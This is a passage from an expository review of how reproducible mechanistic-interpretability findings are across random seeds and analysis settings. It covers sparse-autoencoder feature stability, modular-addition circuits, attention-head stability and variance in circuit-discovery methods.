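A simpler remedy is to choose a more stable type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on GPT-2, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. Explained variance is the share of the variation in GPT-2's activity that an SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
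|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60% |

ReLU SAEs have almost no unstable features but reconstruct less well. JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct as well as the larger TopK setting with a third as many unstable features, although they use slightly more latents per token.

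The researchers also combined features from several TopK SAEs. Genomic ensembles can average their maps letter by letter, but SAE latents have no shared order across runs, so the method selects features rather than averaging them. It pools the decoder vectors from all the runs, leaving out any vector whose similarity to one already in the pool is at least 0.7. It then estimates how often each feature recurs, initializes a new SAE with the 16,384 most frequent ones, and trains it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

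The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. Its average description score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, and its score for detecting known concepts from single latents rose from 0.656 to 0.673. Two other benchmark scores, SCR and TPP, fell slightly, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) found both too unreliable for evaluating SAEs. An SAE built from the least frequent features did worse than one trained from random weights on the same amount of text.

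Pooling requires training several SAEs, though a modest number was enough. To fill all 16,384 places, the researchers had to include some features that recurred in only about 30% of runs, and some features became less stable during the final training. They take this as a sign that less stable directions can still help reconstruction.

### Whether stable features are truer

SAEs can be perfectly stable without learning anything. If every run used the same random decoder vectors and never changed them, all the dictionaries would be identical. SAEs with less extreme restrictions can also score well on standard tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of SAEs at random values or kept them close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for editing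 the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. A method that makes SAEs agree may therefore only impose a preference for one solution, much as a penalty on large weights made every linear model with two tied inputs split the weight equally between them.

Stability is more informative when the training procedure does not force it. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable features disappeared. They propose using stability to filter out features that may be artefacts. Rare features tend to be unstable, so the filter also removes some real features, and could remove a latent for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

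Low agreement between runs also doesn't prove that an SAE missed the true features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data made from 80 known features. The best 80 latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. Most of the disagreement probably came from the other 80 latents, which are included in PW-MCC but not in the comparison with the true features.

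More stable types of SAE may not recover more true features. On GPT-2, JumpReLU had fewer unstable features than TopK. But when Korznikov and colleagues made data from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, TopK recovered 43% of them and JumpReLU only 7% to 9%, although both had an explained variance of 0.71. The datasets are too different to compare the two results directly.

How to interpret the unstable features depends largely on whether the language model uses individual directions. The artificial data with 20 features in a plane did have true directions, but the SAEs failed to find them. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered these directions by subtracting the features that the SAEs had identified well and grouping what remained, but they had to know how many were missing. In a real model, a concept may instead occupy a whole plane, and any two directions that span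 the plane would describe it equally well. A method that always chose the same two would be more repeatable but no more correct, so it would be better to report the plane.

Changing the model's activity along a feature and observing the output gives more direct evidence of what the model uses, but the result can also depend on the seed. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) used directions from 15 SAEs to try to reproduce a known effect inside an astronomy model. All 15 did better than a random direction, but changing only the seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points. Only two beat a much simpler method that uses no SAE and takes the difference between the model's average activity in two conditions.

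## Attention heads in language models trained again from new seeds

In the SAE experiments, the language model stayed fixed and only the tool for interpreting it changed. Retraining the language model from a new seed shows whether its components, such as attention heads and circuits, come out the same. The universality hypothesis predicts that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits. If it is true, researchers who work out a circuit in one model know roughly what to expect in similar models.

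### Adding on a clock face and on a pizza

A well-known challenge to this hypothesis comes from arithmetic. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. A clock face works modulo 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. The networks learn a vector for each number, and in the two networks that the researchers analysed most closely, these vectors lay on circles. On each circle, the number t has the angle

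θ_t = 2πkt / 59

where k is a whole number that sets the order of the numbers around that circle.

The clock method adds the two angles. On a 12-hour clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the angle of 1. A network that stores angles as points needs multiplication to do this, for example

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

Attention can supply the multiplication, because it multiplies the information from each token by a weight that itself depends on the tokens.

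The pizza method averages the two points instead. The average of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, at an angle of 15°. Every other pair that adds up to 1 has its average on the same line through the centre, at either 15° or 195°, and doubling either angle gives 30°. The network only has to find which line the average is on, like choosing a pair of opposite pizza slices. This requires absolute values, which ReLU units can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

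Each method gives every possible answer c a score:

clock: cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

pizza: |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| · cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

Both scores are normally highest for the correct answer. The pizza score is also multiplied by the distance of the average from the centre, which is 0.97 for 0 and 1 but 0.26 for 10 and 3. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, the average is the centre itself, so the score is zero for every answer. There are no exact opposites modulo 59, but near-opposites are still hard to classify. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

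The table compares two networks that both add perfectly. One has constant attention, which gives every token the same weight, and the other has ordinary attention. Gradient similarity measures whether the output responds in the same way to both inputs, as it should in the pizza method. Distance irrelevance is near 0 if the correct answer's score depends only on the difference between the inputs, and near 1 if that difference hardly matters.

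| Measure | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention partway between constant and ordinary. Those closer to constant attention mostly used the pizza method, and those closer to ordinary attention mostly used the clock method, with a sharp change in between. The method therefore depended more on the design than on the seed, although the researchers report that the starting weights can matter. The two methods cover only a minority of the networks. About 34% of the accurate one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others used arrangements that the researchers did not fully explain.

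### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

Two later papers, which share some authors, argue that these networks have much more in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

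The networks do something similar but less exact. Each neuron follows a wave of one frequency, so it is active for a group of possible answers that lie close together on one circle. Neurons with another frequency respond to a different group. The network adds up their contributions, and the correct answer scores highest because it belongs to a group at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues accept that the clock and pizza circuits differ in detail but regard them as two implementations of one algorithm, much as two programs can follow the same search procedure but store their lists differently.

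Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that even the internal geometry is the same. They start from an earlier finding that the input to a typical first-layer neuron is close to

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are shifts that the neuron learns. If the two shifts are equal, this becomes

(cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ

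which depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle. That is the pizza method's average multiplied by 2. In a true clock network, the neurons would receive the angle θ_a + θ_b instead.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined Zhong and colleagues' published clock network. For the frequency they show, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the inputs formed the same disc as in the pizza network. They also trained 703 networks (703 of each design, according to the appendix) and compared the shifts their neurons had learned. On a standard measure of distance, the distributions of these shifts differed by only 0.02 between networks with constant and ordinary attention, while both differed by about 0.1 from a design without attention. They conclude that the textbook clock does not arise in practice.

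This is good evidence that the neurons in both networks start from the same information. The differences in the table remain, because later weights can use the same disc in different ways. Only one network's outputs depend strongly on the distance between its inputs. How similar the networks are depends on which parts researchers compare and how much detail they ignore. One design, which receives the two numbers side by side, formed a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc. The researchers still count it as the same family, because flattening the doughnut in a particular way gives the disc. They acknowledge that their results cover only modular addition.

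### What counts as the same head

Comparing language models also requires defining when their components correspond. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond: they do the same job, form at the same point in training, sit in similar layers, connect to similar components, or occupy similar regions of weight space. Trott treats doing the same job as the minimum requirement and the others as supporting evidence.

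A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so retraining may not preserve it. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a study that finds two heads that handle noun phrases, heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model. Nobody should expect the heads with those numbers to handle noun phrases after retraining, but a claim that some heads in the middle layers do so could still hold.

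### Matching heads across 1,210 models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads on a much larger scale. They trained 24 configurations of small models 50 times each. These models had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feedforward networks, and were trained with one of two optimisers. They also trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, five times with each optimiser, for a total of 26 configurations and 1,210 models.

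The researchers compared heads by their attention patterns. A head's pattern for a given prompt is a table with one row per token. Each row shows how the head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, and sums to 1. Two models given the same prompt produce tables with the same rows and columns, so the researchers could compare the patterns directly.

They took one trained model as the anchor and calculated the stability of each of its heads in three steps. For head i in the anchor and head j in a retrained model, they first averaged the cosine similarity of the two patterns over 100 prompts:

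s(i, j) = average over prompts p of cos(Aᵢ(p), Bⱼ(p))

They then found the head in the same layer of the retrained model with the highest similarity to head i, and averaged these best matches over all the retrained models:

stability of head i = average over retrained models of maxⱼ s(i, j)

If a head's best matches in three retrained models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its stability is 0.8.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one model with 8 layers of 8 heads, the average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers grew as models got deeper and was largest in the models with 8 and 12 layers, whose least stable layer was usually 40% to 80% of the way through. The 12-layer model, GPT-2 small, also trained on a different and larger collection of text, and its results rest on only four comparisons per optimiser.

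A head could get a low score just because its counterpart formed in a different layer. Bali and colleagues checked this by searching every layer for the best match. Stability rose only slightly and still dipped in the middle layers. Most heads matched a head in the same layer, although middle-layer heads more often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

### How much similarity to expect from unrelated heads

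A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret because the paper gives no random baseline. As with SAE latents, taking the best match raises the score even when heads are unrelated. Suppose the similarities between unrelated heads are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 8 would average about 0.64, and the best of 16 about 0.68. Several heads in the anchor can also match the same head in the retrained model, so a high score does not mean that each has its own counterpart.

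Chance similarity also depends on the length of the prompt. Take one head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far and another that puts all its attention on the previous token. In a prompt of n tokens, the cosine similarity between them is

√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n)

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 words, and attributed this to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of the fall would happen even if the heads matched no worse than before, because any mismatch costs more in a long prompt.

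The dip in the middle layers may have a similar cause. The researchers also compared heads within a single model and found that heads in early and late layers closely resembled their neighbours, while those in the middle were more distinctive. A head that resembles its neighbours will have an excellent match in any retrained model, but a distinctive head will have a good match only if the retrained model has formed the same pattern. A fairer score would measure how far a head's best match exceeds its typical similarity to other heads in the layer. This correction would probably make the dip smaller but might not remove it.

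Attention patterns also show only which tokens a head takes information from, not what information it passes on. Two heads that both attend to the previous token score close to 1 even if one copies the token's identity and the other its part of speech. Two heads might also score low even though they extract the same fact, because they take it from different tokens.

### Weight decay and steadier heads

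Bali and colleagues noticed that layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. In the 8- and 12-layer configurations, the correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.84. In the 2-layer models it was always 1 or −1, because there were only two points. This led them to compare Adam, a common optimiser, with AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

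AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feedforward networks, but the gains were small in the 2- and 4-layer models that had them. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, usually stayed almost the same. As with robustness training in genomics, changing the training method affected the interpretation far more than the accuracy.

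According to the published settings, the AdamW runs of GPT-2 small used twice the learning rate of the Adam runs, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay. The smaller models used the same learning rate with both optimisers, and the 8-layer results point in the same direction as those for GPT-2 small.

Weight decay could make heads agree by favouring one solution over others that predict equally well, as it did in the linear model with two tied inputs. It could also raise the similarity score without making the heads work more alike. Suppose one head gives 88% of its attention to token 1 and 12% to token 2, while a head in another model does the reverse. Their patterns have a similarity of 0.27. If smaller weights halve the scores used to compute these percentages, the split becomes 73% to 27% and the similarity rises to 0.65, although the heads still attend mostly to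 different tokens. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing models whose attention is equally concentrated, or by testing whether matched heads have the same effect on the output.

### Unstable heads and the residual stream

To test whether the unstable heads affect predictions or can be ignored, Bali and colleagues set each head's output to zero and measured how much perplexity rose. They then calculated the correlation between stability and this rise within each layer. They found that the correlations tended to become more negative in deeper layers, and concluded that unstable heads matter more towards the end of a model.

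The test gives no reason to dismiss unstable heads, but it is only weak evidence that the most important heads are the hardest to reproduce. Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and each one for an 8-head layer is based on only eight points. With eight points, a correlation must be above about 0.7 or below about -0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Removing one head at a time can also understate its importance, because transformers sometimes have backup heads that take over when the main ones fail.

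The researchers also report that the residual stream, to which all the heads add their output, is much more stable than the heads themselves. That would help explain how models with different heads make similar predictions. But they measured the residual stream with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which calculates how similar a model's activity is for every pair of examples, then compares those similarities between two models. CKA does not compare individual components, and rotating all the activity in one model leaves the result unchanged.

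A CKA of 0.9 and a head stability of 0.7 are therefore on different scales, with different chance levels. In the simplest version of CKA, two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 100 examples and 512 dimensions, would score about 0.84. This shows how high a chance score can be, but it is not the baseline for the researchers' results, because real activity is less evenly spread and they used another version of CKA. They could compare the two more fairly by also applying CKA to the heads' outputs, with a baseline for each.

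### What stays the same across seeds

Simple heads can form on a very regular schedule. Trott studied "1-back" heads, which attend to the previous token, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights. The score for each head is the average share of attention that a token gives to the one before it:

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1)

where the sum runs from the second token of a sentence to the last. Trott followed the highest-scoring head in each model through training. Strong 1-back attention appeared after roughly 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in every size of model. The curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for different sizes 0.95. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

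The position of these heads varied much more. In the smallest model, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. The correlation of 0.99 also partly reflects the shape of the curves, since any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and notes that showing what they do would require changing them and seeing how predictions change.

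*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) provides a more direct test, using a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers studied GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their seed. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. For each model, the researchers tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads to find the smallest one that could carry the information the task depends on.

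In each of the five retrained models, two heads were enough to carry the required share of the effect, and only one pair among the 144 heads did so. GPT-2 small, which has a different training history, needed three. These counts depend on the threshold chosen for that share. With a stricter threshold, one language model's count rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training, although its accuracy stayed the same.

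Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied the same task in Pythia models at many points in training. The circuit they found works in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that one name, John, has already appeared twice.
2. "S-inhibition" heads use this to direct later heads away from John.
3. "Name-mover" heads copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

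Individual heads changed roles while these steps continued. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. A similar change occurred in a task where the model has to end a range of years with a later year. The main "successor" head, which favours the next item in a sequence, lost this role late in training just as a head in layer 11 gained it. Yet each of the three steps generally accounted for more than half of the effect the researchers measured at that stage, and the last step for more than 70%. The same steps appeared in models with up to 2.8 billion weights, with small differences in which types of head carried them out.

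Tigges and colleagues used one training run for each model size, so their results show that heads can be replaced during training but don't measure how much heads differ between seeds. Their measures test whether the expected steps still matter, and could miss another method working alongside those steps. The researchers chose tasks that small models can do, and warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

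### Heads that are real in one model and absent from the next

Bali and colleagues warn that circuits nobody has checked across retrained models may be chance artefacts. A chance artefact could be a circuit that doesn't exist, perhaps reported because of noise in the method, or one that exists only because of the seed. Retraining tests how widely a mechanism occurs, but only experiments on the original model can show whether that model uses it.

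*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets. In most of the networks, attention in layer 1 matched distant brackets, and restoring its activity fully recovered the correct output. A network trained from one additional seed reached similar accuracy using attention in layer 0 instead. A researcher who had trained only that network would have correctly identified a different circuit.

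The random seed can determine whether a model forms a mechanism at all. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested ten seeds of each of five Pythia sizes on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned the repetition task. All ten seeds of the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned it, but at different points in training. The ability appeared suddenly, just as some heads learned to attend to the previous token and others learned a copying pattern.

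Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns from the first saved version of a model that could do the task and inserted them into the version saved just before. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. This is strong evidence that the model uses those patterns, even though a model trained from another seed never formed them. But the seeds that failed were less accurate on the task, so they differ from retrained models that reach the same answer by different mechanisms.

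Differences between model families are larger still. Bhardia et al. (2026) compared transformers with 1.7 billion to 9 billion weights. Alibaba's Qwen models consistently relied on a few attention heads to supply the information a task needed. In other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. Families differ in their data and design as well as their seeds, so this comparison cannot show which caused the difference.

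Recurrence across seeds matters more when a circuit is meant to explain something outside the model. Bali and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data about a disease, where a circuit should not count as an explanation of the disease unless it recurs across seeds. Even in one model, a finding may hold only at one stage of training. A monitor attached to head 6 in layer 4 of Pythia 160M would have stopped detecting the name-moving step at about 30 billion tokens, although the model still completed the sentences correctly.

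## Circuits found repeatedly in one language model

Before comparing circuits between retrained models, researchers need to know how much circuits differ between searches of the same model. If two such searches find circuits that share only half their connections, a similar mismatch between two models is not evidence that the models work differently. In several papers from 2026, researchers repeated the search in a single model with new prompts or settings. The circuits often changed considerably, and the researchers disagree about what the changes mean.

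### From edge scores to a circuit

Automatic search methods treat a transformer as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feedforward networks, and an edge joins two nodes if one can pass information to the other through the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, according to Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026).

Researchers measure an edge's effect using pairs of prompts. For example, the clean prompt "The book on the table" needs a singular verb next, and the corrupted prompt "The books on the table" needs a plural one. A metric M, such as the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs, measures how strongly the model favours the clean answer. The researchers run the model on the clean prompt but replace the activity on one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. The edge's effect is the resulting change in M. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical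 Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) estimates that this takes two runs per edge and prompt, which comes to 65 million runs for 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

EAP score = (a₁ − a₀) · ∂M/∂a

Here a₁ is the edge's activity on the clean prompt, a₀ is its activity on the corrupted prompt, and ∂M/∂a is the slope of the metric with respect to that activity. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every edge.

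The estimate is poor when the slope varies. Suppose the activity rises from 0 to 2, and M rises by 3 per unit until the activity reaches 1, then stays flat. The true effect is 3. The slope at the clean prompt is 0, which gives a score of 0, and the slope at the corrupted prompt is 3, which gives 6. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over K steps between the two prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, write it as

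EAP-IG score = (a₁ − a₀) · (1/K) Σ ∂M(xₖ)/∂a

where xₖ is a numerical blend of the prompts, k/K of the way from corrupted to clean, and k runs from 0 to K − 1. In the example, half the steps have a slope of 3 and half a slope of 0, so the average is 1.5 and the score is 3.

To extract a circuit, researchers average each edge's score over many prompts, rank the edges by absolute score and keep a chosen number of the highest-ranked ones. They then remove edges that no longer lead anywhere. To test the circuit, they disable all edges outside it by fixing each at its corrupted value.

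The cut can turn tiny changes in the scores into a different circuit. Suppose two sets of prompts give these averages, and the analyst keeps three edges:

| Edge | First set of prompts | Second set of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The first circuit contains A, B and C, and the second contains A, B and D. They share two of the four edges that appear in either, so their Jaccard index is 0.5, although no score changed by more than 0.02. The random baseline is much lower. Two random circuits of k edges in a model with N edges have an expected index of about k/(2N − k). In GPT-2 small, this is 0.003 for 200 edges and 0.18 for 10,000.

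### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. They calculated exact effects in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification and on completing a range of years with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. When they used EAP's estimates instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

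The variation in exact effects is real, since an edge can matter more for some prompts than for others. Averaging over prompts removes much of it. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the two are equal. Errors of this size hardly affect the strongest edges but can change the order of those near the cut-off.

The researchers then ran EAP-IG on three tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and an instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. The third task was subject–verb agreement, as in the example with the books. They changed the prompts in three ways, including a bootstrap, which draws a new dataset from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

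| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets from the same source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues take the higher figures in the other rows as a sign that the general mechanism survives changes in wording. Oddly, though, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and so has fewer distinct examples. The paraphrasing average also covers only two of the three tasks.

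Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and Méloux and colleagues conclude that reliable circuits are harder to find in larger models. Llama and GPT-2 also differ in design and training data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

Changing the analyst's settings had a larger effect. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared three edges, an index of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. Some overlaps for indirect object identification were just as low, but they reveal little about how the model does the task, because those circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

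Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They point out that instability does not prove that a model has several equally valid circuits, because some of it may come from small samples or rough estimates, which better methods could improve.

### Better scores and different sentence types

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the instability to the way EAP-IG weights its gradients. EAP-IG gives every step equal weight, even if most of the change in an edge's activity happens in a few steps. Their alternative, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the change in activity during that step:

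CEAP score = Σ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ) · ∂M(xₖ)/∂a

Their proof includes an example in which the input moves from 0 to 3 and one edge behaves as follows:

| Input | Change in activity | Slope of the metric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The EAP-IG score is the total change in activity, 5/3, times the average slope, 2/3, which gives 10/9, or 1.11. The CEAP score is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67, which is the edge's true effect. Both methods correctly score a second edge, which has a constant slope and a true effect of 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the two edges in the wrong order.

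Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the metric is a sum of separate contributions. Transformers combine information in more complicated ways, and a correct ranking may not be repeatable, so they also tested CEAP on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits found with each set. CEAP circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG circuits or more. The researchers plot the gain for each task and circuit size but give no overall figure. CEAP circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about as well as EAP-IG circuits, so the gain in stability did not come from picking irrelevant edges.

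Better scoring cannot remove differences that exist in the model. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each subject–verb prompt in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. The circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", for example, had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap index of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model favored the correct verb form by 0.120 in probability, and the prompt's own circuit favored it by 0.072, but the first prompt's circuit favored the wrong form by 0.224. Using the second prompt's circuit on the first prompt did less harm, as it still favored the correct form by 0.257, compared with 0.353 in the full model.

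Researchers who average scores over several templates may therefore be mixing several circuits. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task with countless possible phrasings.

They also found a problem with a common test, which divides the circuit's change in M by the full model's change. If M changes by 0.01 in the full model and by 0.21 in the circuit, the ratio is 21, although the difference is only 0.2. Extremely bad scores on single prompts usually came from small denominators like this one, rather than from a circuit that behaved very differently from the model.

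### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether circuits with different edges also compute different things. In their main task, copying, the model reads five random words, a target word and ten other words, then the first five again, and must produce the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to more common, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers made three sets of prompts for each of the five conditions and used each set to find a circuit in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

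They used ACDC, which goes through the edges and removes each one if doing so changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. In models with more than 160 million weights, ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same sizes recovered only 2% to 15%. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so its highest-scoring edges may not form a connected path.

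The random baseline in the table follows from the share of edges that ACDC kept.

| Model | Edges in the model | Share kept | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 |
| Pythia 160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 |
| Pythia 410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 |
| Pythia 1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 |
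| Pythia 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 |

Here the models belong to one family, and overlap still tends to fall as size increases. The 1B model is an exception, but it has fewer layers and heads than the 410M model, and therefore far fewer edges. This suggests that overlap depends on the number of possible routes as well as the number of weights.

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. To see whether this reflected different mechanisms, the researchers took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges that appeared in only one. They compared the gain in accuracy on that condition with the average gain on the other four:

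transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

If the extra edges add 50 points on their own condition and 45 on the others, the transfer efficiency is 90%. The measured efficiency ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest. The same number of random edges added only 1% to 3%. Edges that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common words.

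Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation. They attribute it to the model having several routes for the same information, so ACDC can remove one if it keeps another, and small differences in the prompts determine which one it keeps. In models above 70 million weights, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same procedure also detected real differences when the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue. The circuits it found in those models differed in function as well as structure.

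However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. They also found that the test method can hide such differences. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any node in the circuit. Doing so raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

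### Different settings and different conclusions

Mahale varied the analyst's choices instead of the words, to test whether two competent analysts studying the same model would write compatible accounts of it, as EU rules on documenting high-risk AI systems might require. Mahale studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, combining published options for seven choices, including the scoring method, the metric and the way of corrupting prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

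Pairs of circuits had a median Jaccard index of only 0.04 and an average of 0.14. A fixed program then generated a short statement of each circuit's size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Pairs of combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement described a large circuit in the early layers (41%), and the next most common described a small one in the late layers (28%). These two descriptions need not contradict each other, since a small circuit may contain only the last steps of a longer process.

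When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27.46% of the time, against 42.30% for random circuits. The real circuits' overall advantage comes from circuits of up to 200 edges. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the statements were more consistent for random circuits, because that many random edges touch almost every component and nearly always produce the same description.

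Mahale also tested whether the circuits do the same job, as a direct reply to Bayat Makou and colleagues. For each pair, the test compared which prompts each circuit got right. The pairs agreed on 60% of prompts on average, counting a prompt if both were right or both were wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that two circuits with the same accuracies would reach if their errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The measured kappa was 0.0146, and Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

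Low kappa is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Suppose two circuits each get 95 of 100 prompts right and miss a different five. They agree on 90 prompts, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero even though either circuit could usually replace the other. Two circuits that answer at random will also have a kappa near zero. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and accuracy at the least accurate size was about 51%, close to that of a random choice between the two names in the prompt.

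The choice of prompts may have lowered kappa further. Mahale's five seeds select different prompts, and the paper does not say whether both circuits in a pair were scored on the same prompts. If they were not, most pairs would have unrelated errors regardless of what the circuits computed.

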